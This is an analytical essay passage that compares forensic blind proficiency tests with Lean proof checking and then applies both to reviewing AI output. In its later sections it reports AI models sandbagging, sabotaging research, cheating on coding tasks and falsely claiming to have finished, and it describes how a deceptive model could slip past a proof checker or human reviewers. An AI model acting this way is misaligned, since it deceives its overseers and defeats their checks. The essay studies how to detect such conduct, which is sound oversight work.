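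Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report the results of 51 mock cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The laboratory's 11 firearms examiners made 570 determinations. For 12 of them, all involving bullets, nobody could establish the right answer, because the staff had not marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. Another 29 involved items that were unsuitable for comparison, and the examiners recognised all of these. The remaining 529 comparisons came out as follows:

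| Items compared | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 83 (43%) | 109 (57%) | 0 |
| Bullets, different guns | 13 (18%) | 59 (82%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 184 (95%) | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 24 (34%) | 47 (66%) | 0 |
| All items, same gun | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| All items, different guns | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

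Neuman and colleagues put the overall share of inconclusive answers at 40.3% when the total includes unsuitable items and 42.5% when it doesn't.

The examiners based all 13 bullet exclusions on differences in design features, such as the number of grooves. When two guns had the same design features, the examiners never excluded a match between their bullets. Neuman and colleagues explain that different ammunition, damage or wear can make two bullets from one gun look different, so examiners want stronger evidence for an exclusion than for an identification. The laboratory chose difficult material to find the limits of the method, so the share of inconclusive answers in real cases may be lower.

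The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if the evidence justifies it, but staff did not consistently record in advance which comparisons they expected to be inconclusive. It is therefore hard to tell how many of the 225 inconclusive answers reflected poor evidence and how many reflected excessive caution.

### How low the error rate could be

Examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, or about 8% if only the 37 definite answers count. For false exclusions, the upper limits are about 0.8% of all same-gun comparisons and 1.1% of definite answers.

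All these limits are too low, because comparisons within a case are not independent. If an examiner compares one damaged bullet with ten others, the same damage affects all ten comparisons. At the extreme, if all the comparisons in a case were right or wrong together, there would be at most 51 independent trials, and the limit for either kind of error would be at least 6%.

The tests were also spread unevenly among examiners. Two had primary responsibility for 87 of the 143 different-gun comparisons, and two others had none. If unreliable examiners are as rare as in the FBI's firearms study, a programme this small could easily miss one.

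Each result is also the agreed answer of two examiners, and the second can normally see the first one's conclusion. Courts receive the agreed answer, so it is the right thing to measure for them, but it doesn't show how accurate either examiner would be alone. From 2018, the laboratory documented consultations between examiners, and in the blind tests up to mid-2021 it recorded only one consultation that arose from different conclusions. The first examiner had called two distorted bullets inconclusive, while the second had correctly declared an identification. After discussing the marks, they reported an inconclusive result.

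Disagreement was more common when the second examiner could not see the first one's answer. The firearms section blindly verifies about one case a month, and by the end of 2018 the two examiners had reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 cases. They settled all eight by discussion. The contrast suggests that examiners who can see a colleague's answer tend to go along with it, as some of the FBI's experts suspected after the Mayfield error. But managers choose the cases for blind verification, and they may have picked harder ones.

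### What changes when examiners recognise a test

Examiners recognised some of the disguised tests, so their answers on those could be compared with their answers on the rest. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made this comparison with Stout and his colleagues in a 2025 paper. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports their main finding, that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised a test. If they gave that answer on 40% of unrecognised tests, for example, they would give it on about 57% of recognised ones. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, examiners had recognised 20% of the bullet comparisons and 18% of the cartridge-case comparisons.

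If examiners answer "inconclusive" on tests where they would declare an identification in a real case, open studies will miss some of the false identifications that occur in casework. Scurich and his co-authors also noted that firearms examiners in a 2022 survey estimated that about 20% of their casework results were inconclusive, compared with more than 50% of results in some open studies.

The finding met with objections. Max Guyll, a psychologist who has run a large open study of cartridge-case comparison, told Undark that several problems with the data prevent firm conclusions, but he declined to discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that the paper quoted his testimony without important context, and that comparing national studies with one laboratory's tests was "comparing apples to oranges". Stout is also cautious, because the laboratory designed the programme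 for quality control and had few participants compared with the roughly 900 firearms examiners he estimates there are in the United States.

The results in the table support Weller's second point. In the FBI's open study, examiners gave inconclusive answers on about 20% of bullet comparisons from the same gun, compared with 57% in Houston. For cartridge cases from the same gun, the FBI rate was higher, at 24% compared with 5% in Houston. Differences in guns, ammunition and damage evidently matter so much that comparing the two programmes can't isolate the effect of knowing about a test.

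Comparing tests within Houston avoids much of this problem, but the tests that examiners recognised were not a random sample. Whatever revealed a test, such as an old gun from the reference collection, might also have made the marks easier or harder to compare. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised any tests. Among examiners with primary responsibility for at least 50 comparisons, the share of inconclusive answers ranged from 11% to 81%, largely because some received many more bullets than others. If the three who recognised tests had more difficult items, they would have given more inconclusive answers even without recognising any tests.

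The journal's editor told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation after people raised concerns about the paper. It is unclear whether the investigation has ended or what it found, so the 43.5% figure is best treated as provisional.

Itiel Dror, who led the experiment with five fingerprint examiners and their old cases, drew a much stronger conclusion in a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, writing that the Houston data refute the validity of all black-box studies as conducted so far. That goes too far, because even if the effect is real, a rise in inconclusive answers on tests that examiners recognise does not show that they make more false identifications when they are unaware of a test. Houston's examiners made none, but they gave so few definite answers on items fired from different guns that this is only mildly reassuring.

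Researchers could not easily have hidden those studies from the participants. Monson and colleagues point out that laws protecting human research subjects required the researchers to tell the examiners about the FBI study. The Houston laboratory tests its own employees as part of quality control, and told them about this before the programme began.

### Fingerprints and the database search

For fingerprint tests, staff volunteers leave prints on objects or cards, and the local sheriff's office adds their full sets of prints to its database under false names. Examiners then search the database and decide whether any candidate matches. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE) at Iowa State University helped assess two years of these tests. The tests covered 376 prints in 144 cases, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*.

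The examiners made no false identifications, and when the software returned the right person, they overlooked the match only twice. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints, although the source was always in the database. The main cause was the search, which placed the right person among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. An open test in which examiners compare two prints they are given would not have revealed this weakness.

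The failed searches also provide some evidence about false identifications. Examiners searched for about 92% of the prints, so in roughly 200 searches the ten leading candidates were all the wrong people. Houston's examiners made no false identifications in these searches, unlike the FBI's examiners, who faced the same situation in the Mayfield case. If the searches were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate of false identifications in this situation at no more than about 1.5%. But Houston's tests used a local database, which is less likely to contain a close non-match than the FBI's national one.

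Examiners reached the right conclusion on 68% of the prints that software rated in the best quality category, but on only 31% of those in the worst.

### Cost and the shortage of imitators

Supplies for blind tests are cheap in most sections of the laboratory. In 2018, the laboratory spent about $30,000 on them, almost all for toxicology blood samples, and about $28,000 on commercial open tests. The firearms tests needed no extra supplies, and the fingerprint tests cost $20. Labour is the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues did not estimate its cost, but they suggest that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

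The blind tests also reveal faults unrelated to an examiner's judgment. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added another check. After a refrigerator holding 529 samples failed, the 16 blind tests among them still had their known alcohol levels. In another case, the answer key was wrong. An analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample the quality division believed was pure cocaine, and further testing showed that the analyst was right. The quality division had probably contaminated the sample.

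Few other forensic laboratories have published results from blind tests. Military laboratories have long used them for quality control but have not published their data in scientific journals, and the government laboratory in Ontario has run a modest number. Many small laboratories have no separate quality division to prepare the cases. They would also need police officers willing to let the laboratory use their names, access to police records, and an intermediary between examiners and investigators. Even Houston had not obtained permission to put fictitious profiles into the national DNA database when *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* was published.

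A laboratory with few examiners also gets fewer tests from each volunteer. An examiner who sees the same volunteer's fingerprints twice may recognise them, so Houston uses each set for at most one test per examiner. One volunteer can therefore supply ten tests in a laboratory with ten examiners, but only two in a laboratory with two.

Results also accumulate slowly. To lower the limit on false identifications to 1% of definite answers, Houston would need about 300 correct exclusions in its firearms tests. It collected 37 in five and a half years, a pace at which 300 would take about 45 years. Several laboratories could reach that number much sooner by pooling their results and sharing test material. Houston has given blood samples to other laboratories for pilot programmes, and *Blind Testing and Blind Verification in Firearms* (Grimaldi, Hundl and colleagues, 2023) offered a workshop for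 laboratories that wanted to start their own. But open tests are enough for accreditation, so laboratories have little outside pressure to do the extra work.

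## Checking a proof by computer instead of reading it

Houston's blind tests measure how well people judge by inspection, but a person still decides every case. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the judging. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of computer code, about 17 million lines. Reading one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

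The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some "trivial" ones that mathematicians already understand. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge published a four-page note with the code but no paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Experts nevertheless certified the proof as correct the next day.

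### What a proof checker does

An ordinary mathematical proof skips steps that readers can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians for checking proofs this way.

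A Lean proof consists of a statement and instructions for proving it. Lean expands the instructions into a long series of elementary steps, such as replacing an expression with an equal one or applying an earlier theorem to a case that meets its conditions. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Proofs can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 formally proved theorems.

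Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it took great ingenuity. The reliability of the author and of most of Lean therefore doesn't matter, provided that Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, works. The kernel applies the same rules to proofs written by people and by AI. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, was led by Hales and took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

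### When the kernel itself is wrong

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. An outdated copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it too, because of a different bug that its developers had already fixed. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the team produced a fix within an hour of learning about the kernel's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design, so checkers with a common design can have the same bugs.

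Lawrence Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argued that Lean puts too much into its kernel. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, which was a fair criticism of the record up to then. But the false proof needed two unrelated bugs to get through, and a current copy of nanoda would have rejected it.

Developers have since built checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes creating one of them, con-leche, with Claude's help. Its proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships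 with Verified Kernels* (2026). The two versions are unlikely to share such a bug, so a false proof that passes one would very probably fail the other.

Claude wrote con-leche and its reliability proof, and also helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The verification did not rely on Claude alone, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's reliability proof, and the community used several checkers that Claude did not write.

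### How the proof came to be accepted

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib |
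| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared its theorem with a separate file containing only the statement |
| Is every step valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof |

Dozens of people running the same program can rule out a faulty computer or a tampered copy, but a bug in that program would mislead them all. Using different checkers gives better protection. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026), published within hours of the announcement, reports that Nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on a large computer and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Older copies of con-leche and its translation gave no verdict because of a known gap in the software, which did not support one construction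 in the proof. Sutherland fairly recorded this as neither an acceptance nor a rejection.

Checking an untrusted proof by computer also carries a security risk, because Lean code can run commands while it compiles. A malicious author could try to interfere with the check or damage the computer. For this reason, Buzzard isolated Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of his machine. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community ran the final checks on an exported list of definitions and steps, which cannot run commands.

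Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version. He had also checked the original independently.

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of AI, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it doesn't fully prove. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct well before they could follow it.

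### The right statement and no extra assumptions

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers" and forget that Lean counts 0 as one of them. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal version is false. Its negation therefore has a valid one-line proof, which an author could present as a computer-checked refutation of Fermat even though it has no bearing on positive numbers.

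The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Mathlib's statement fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. (Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the statement has to exclude 1, where mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined.) Mathematicians had also settled the wording by the year before the proof, when *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

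Other statements are much harder to check. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To know exactly what it proved, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since many mistakes would have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof's success would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove, so a reviewer still has to inspect the definitions by reading them, with all the weaknesses of that method.

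Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof, so a dishonest or careless author could assume the hard part of a proof. But Lean can also list every axiom that a theorem depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland and Rubinstein both found only the three standard ones. A subtler trick would be to change the definition of the zeta function in the copy of Mathlib supplied with the proof. Sutherland ruled this out by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones.

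### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Computer checking gives much weaker assurance when some proofs lack code and nobody has checked what the rest prove, as OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which reported solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript.

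About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is weak statistical evidence for trusting the code, because the same error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. A better reason is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. The withdrawals also don't provide an error rate for the other manuscripts, since they include only mistakes that someone noticed within a day.

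Even a manuscript with valid code may claim more than the code proves. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard expected the proofs to pass his tests, but by mid-November nobody had systematically applied those tests to the collection. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside a paper's title could easily have believed that a computer had verified the paper's main claim.

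### What the Yang–Mills committee had to decide

Another of OpenAI's results concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades without a rigorous proof that it exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI's AI produced such a proof in Lean, and five outside experts reviewed it. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* names the physicist David Gross as chair.

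In early November, the committee was checking whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean proof agreed with the written account. It did not need to read the proof line by line. These checks revealed a problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the object constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A kernel could not have detected this, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid.

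The committee then wrote stronger formal tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. This was a better remedy than asking more experts whether the original theorem seemed close enough. The experts used their knowledge of physics to decide which conditions a Yang–Mills theory must satisfy, and the computer checked whether the construction satisfied them.

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A valid proof contains no record of who first had its ideas, so only people who knew the literature could find the omission.

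### Why deception does not help, and where the method stops

A kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof is or why its author wrote it. The kernel rejects a false step whether the AI included it by mistake or to deceive. Graders missed more errors in programs that a model wrote after RLHF, partly because the code had become tangled and hard to read. Tangled code may take a kernel longer to check, but it doesn't make a false step more likely to pass.

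A deceptive author would therefore have to exploit something other than the proof's steps: a misleading statement, an extra axiom, an altered definition, a bug in the checker, or a summary that exaggerates the result. Breitner says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. That is only one expert's experience, and training that rewards a model for every accepted proof could encourage it to try. But reviewers can check for these few tricks directly, which is much easier than searching 17 million lines for a false step.

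The same method works for some software. Lean's website describes how Amazon Web Services uses Lean to verify its language for writing rules about who may access what. Engineers build a model of the software in Lean and prove that the model is secure. The proof covers only the model, so they then test both the model and the real software to check that the two behave the same way.

Most claims that reviewers judge have no universally accepted formal model. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of measurements, but not that anyone took the measurements or that the instrument worked. It could verify the arithmetic in the sabotaged research projects that Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors, but not whether an experiment tested the right question or used a fair comparison. It also could not have identified the sandbagging models in the British auditing game, because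 no proof about a wrong answer can show whether the model was hiding an ability.

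## Which forensic checks carry over to the review of AI output

Few claims in an AI system's report can be stated as theorems for a proof kernel to check, so a person usually has to decide whether to accept them. Forensic laboratories also rely on human judgment to compare fingerprints and bullets, and have developed ways to measure and reduce examiners' errors. AI companies could adapt most of these checks, but some would be weaker because people who review AI output do a different job from forensic examiners.

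### Planted outputs with known answers

AI review can use mock cases like Houston's. Someone outside the review team prepares deceptive outputs, slips them into a reviewer's ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewer accepts. To count false alarms, the same person adds outputs that independent checks have shown to be honest. This should be easier than staging a crime, because it requires no physical evidence or help from the police.

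The test still needs many items. To show, at 95% confidence, that a reviewer misses fewer than 5% of deceptive outputs, the reviewer must catch at least 59 planted outputs without a miss. Someone who missed exactly 5% would do this with a probability of 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or 4.8%. If one output in every hundred is a plant, the test takes 5,900 reviews, or more than five months for someone who does 50 each working day.

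If the reviewer misses one, the requirement rises to 93 planted outputs and 9,300 reviews. Many good reviewers will miss at least one, since someone with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of catching all 59.

A company can discover that inspection is failing much sooner than it can show that inspection works. A reviewer who misses 30% of deceptive outputs, about the rate of Wen and colleagues' programming graders before RLHF, has a 97% chance of missing at least one of the first ten, so the company could detect this within about 1,000 reviews. Pooling several reviewers' results could speed up the test, but the average might hide one very unreliable person, like the participant who made 13 of the 23 false identifications in the FBI's 2025 fingerprint study.

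The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Shenoy and colleagues show that known answers can be used to measure how often people misjudge AI output. But these were open tests, in which participants knew they were in an experiment, and people may behave differently in ordinary work. In a hidden test, someone may act on the planted output, so a company that plants a flaw in a program has to remove it after the reviewer's verdict and before anyone runs the program.

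### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a type of object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

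Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) hid mammograms with known cancers among those of ordinary patients, and radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. In a laboratory session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, radiologists missed 12%. People who rarely find a target tend to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and may also stop searching sooner.

Some of these misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a simple search task when people could correct their previous answer. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same chance with more complicated images of luggage, people still missed many rare targets. Letting reviewers reverse a verdict takes little effort and is worth doing, but it probably won't solve the problem.

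Tests in which about half the items are deceptive may therefore make reviewers look better than they are in ordinary work. Twelve of the 22 projects in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment contained sabotage, a far higher share than any company would expect. Nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for people who spend 90 minutes on a research project instead of a few seconds on an image, so it is unknown how much to correct the test results.

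Planting deceptive outputs also makes them less rare. If 0.1% of real outputs are deceptive and 1% of the queue is planted, the reviewer sees about eleven times as many deceptive outputs as before. Airports use this effect deliberately. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. This may keep screeners alert, but it also means the test can't measure how they would perform without the inserted pictures.

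### A second reviewer who does not know the first verdict

For blind verification, a company would give a second reviewer the original output without the first reviewer's verdict or notes. The second reviewer would have to receive both flagged and accepted outputs, so that they could not infer the first verdict from the request for a second review.

How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same things. If *p* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share of deceptive outputs that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For two reviewers who each miss 30%, this gives:

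| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.0% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 (always the same misses) | 30.0% | 0% |

Adding reviewers helps less and less when their misses are correlated. Three independent reviewers would all miss 2.7% of deceptive outputs. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, all three would miss about 15%. The 15% figure assumes that difficulty varies between outputs according to a beta distribution, a common choice for such models.

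Ulery and colleagues' estimates for fingerprint examiners imply a correlation of about 0.14 between false exclusions. There is no comparable figure for AI reviewers. Shenoy and colleagues' experiment shows that individual auditors missed a lot, but it provides little evidence about whether they tended to miss the same things. None of the auditors detected 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage, which could reflect a high correlation. But projects had fewer than five auditors on average, and each auditor fully identified only about one act in six, so about 14 acts would have gone without a full identification even if their misses had been independent.

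A company could use an AI as the second reviewer, but an AI that shares training data or weights with the model under review may also share its weaknesses. A model from another developer may be more independent, though the company would need to test this with planted outputs.

Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms if either reviewer's flag is enough to stop an output. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 10% of honest outputs would together flag 19% of them. If 1% of outputs were deceptive and the pair caught 91% of those, fewer than 5% of their flags would be correct.

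### Judging an output before reading its explanation

Staged disclosure would require a reviewer to examine the evidence and record a judgment before reading the model's account of it. Someone reviewing a program, for instance, would read the specification, write tests and run them before opening the model's summary of its work. The reviewer would record any change of mind separately, so that an auditor could later see whether the summary had prompted it.

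Two experiments give good reasons to try this. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation increased the effect of a false verdict by a little over 40%. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, teachers stayed too close to a proposed grade they could see was wrong, although no group graded without seeing a proposal.

Recording a first impression is probably not enough, however. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study gave their own answer before seeing GPT-4's but did all their research afterwards, and those who checked a wrong answer from GPT-4 still became more confident in it. It would be better to do the research first, as a fingerprint examiner marks the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. The ten people who researched the questions without AI help did about as well on average as those who had it, but they were not shown the model's answer afterwards,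 so the study did not test what it would add.

The method also needs evidence that exists separately from the explanation. A reviewer can test a program's behaviour or check an answer about a document against the document itself. But a research report may contain only the model's account of what it did. The reviewer would then need the raw data and the logs, preferably recorded by software that the model can't alter.

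Reviewers still need some context, as forensic examiners do. Knowing which tools a model had helps them, because this changes what an honest result should look like. The company's planned release date does not help them judge the model's output.

### Error rates for each kind of task

A single error rate would be as misleading for AI review as it is for bullet comparison. The sandbagging model Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, so an auditor with an excellent record on other tasks could still have missed the sandbagging. One probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues detected most of a model's false denials to business customers but almost none of its false denials to other users.

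The base rate of deception also varies. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. If 29% of outputs were deceptive, the reviewer in the first section's example would be right about 74% of the outputs they flagged, compared with 6.6% at the original base rate of 1%.

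A useful report would follow the Texas commission's advice and give a full table for each kind of task, showing how often reviewers accepted, flagged or were unsure about outputs, separately for honest and deceptive ones. The report should also give the model version, the time allowed and the tools available.

Few companies could fill in such a table quickly. Showing a miss rate below 5% on each of ten kinds of task would take at least 590 planted outputs, or 59,000 reviews if one output in every hundred were planted. A company would have to concentrate on the tasks where a miss would do the most harm, or run open tests with a much higher share of planted outputs and accept that the results may be too favourable.

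### Assessors from outside the company

The 2009 forensic review recommended that public laboratories be independent of the police, and PCAST recommended that people with no stake in the outcome run or help run the tests. In late 2026, two leading AI developers began letting outside assessors work inside their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would have "employee-like access". It also says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

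The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes statements about them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

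| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside the company |

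In its first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to list what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

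The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. Its unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see it.

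Critics say OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

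The critics are right about the promise. Mowshowitz agrees with them but points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to let these organisations in. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, an arrangement that few crime laboratories offer outsiders.

An independent assessor can still be wrong. Kenneth Moses did not work for the FBI, but he knew its conclusion and repeated its mistake. The Spanish police made their own comparison and got it right. The British auditors had no reason to protect the models they examined, but they still cleared one that was sandbagging. Outside assessors' error rates therefore need measuring too.

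An outside assessor could be especially useful for planting deceptive outputs, keeping the answer key, and scoring the company's reviewers, because a company that tests its own staff has an incentive to make the test easy. METR has already run a similar test on software instead of human reviewers, in an exercise that stress-tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another exercise.

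### Reopening past approvals

When DNA tests discredited hair comparison, the FBI had to search for trial transcripts that were sometimes more than 30 years old. An AI company could avoid most of this trouble by recording, for each approval, the output, the model version, the review method and the evidence the reviewer relied on. If the method later proved faulty, the company could find every decision that depended on it and review those outputs again.

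AI review methods do fail in this way. The published figure for the probe that Cooney and colleagues corrected implied at most 4 misses in 100 lies, but the true number was about 27. A developer with stored transcripts and model weights could rerun the corrected probe on all its earlier cases, whereas a crime laboratory has to find the old evidence and an examiner with time to look at it again.

Undoing the consequences is harder. A company can withdraw a model from its own service, but not from people who have downloaded its weights. It also can't reverse every decision its customers made using a false report. A company also has little incentive to look for its own past mistakes. The hair review had two outside partners, agreed definitions of an error and a duty to notify defendants. A similar arrangement for AI would have to specify in advance which failures trigger a review and who must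 be told the results. Redactions could hinder such a review, since outsiders can't reassess an old conclusion without the evidence behind it.

### When training selects the errors

None of these checks removes the largest difference between the two fields, which is that a model trained on people's approval learns from their verdicts, at least indirectly, while a fingerprint does not change in response to its examiners. Database searches do pick out the prints most likely to confuse an examiner, as in the Mayfield case, but the software selects them by similarity and does not learn from the examiner's verdicts.

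Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this point to companies that use AI agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Training rewards the agents for work that reviewers approve of, so it discourages the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they overlook. Even if the agents have no hidden goals, their remaining errors are therefore concentrated where human review is weakest.

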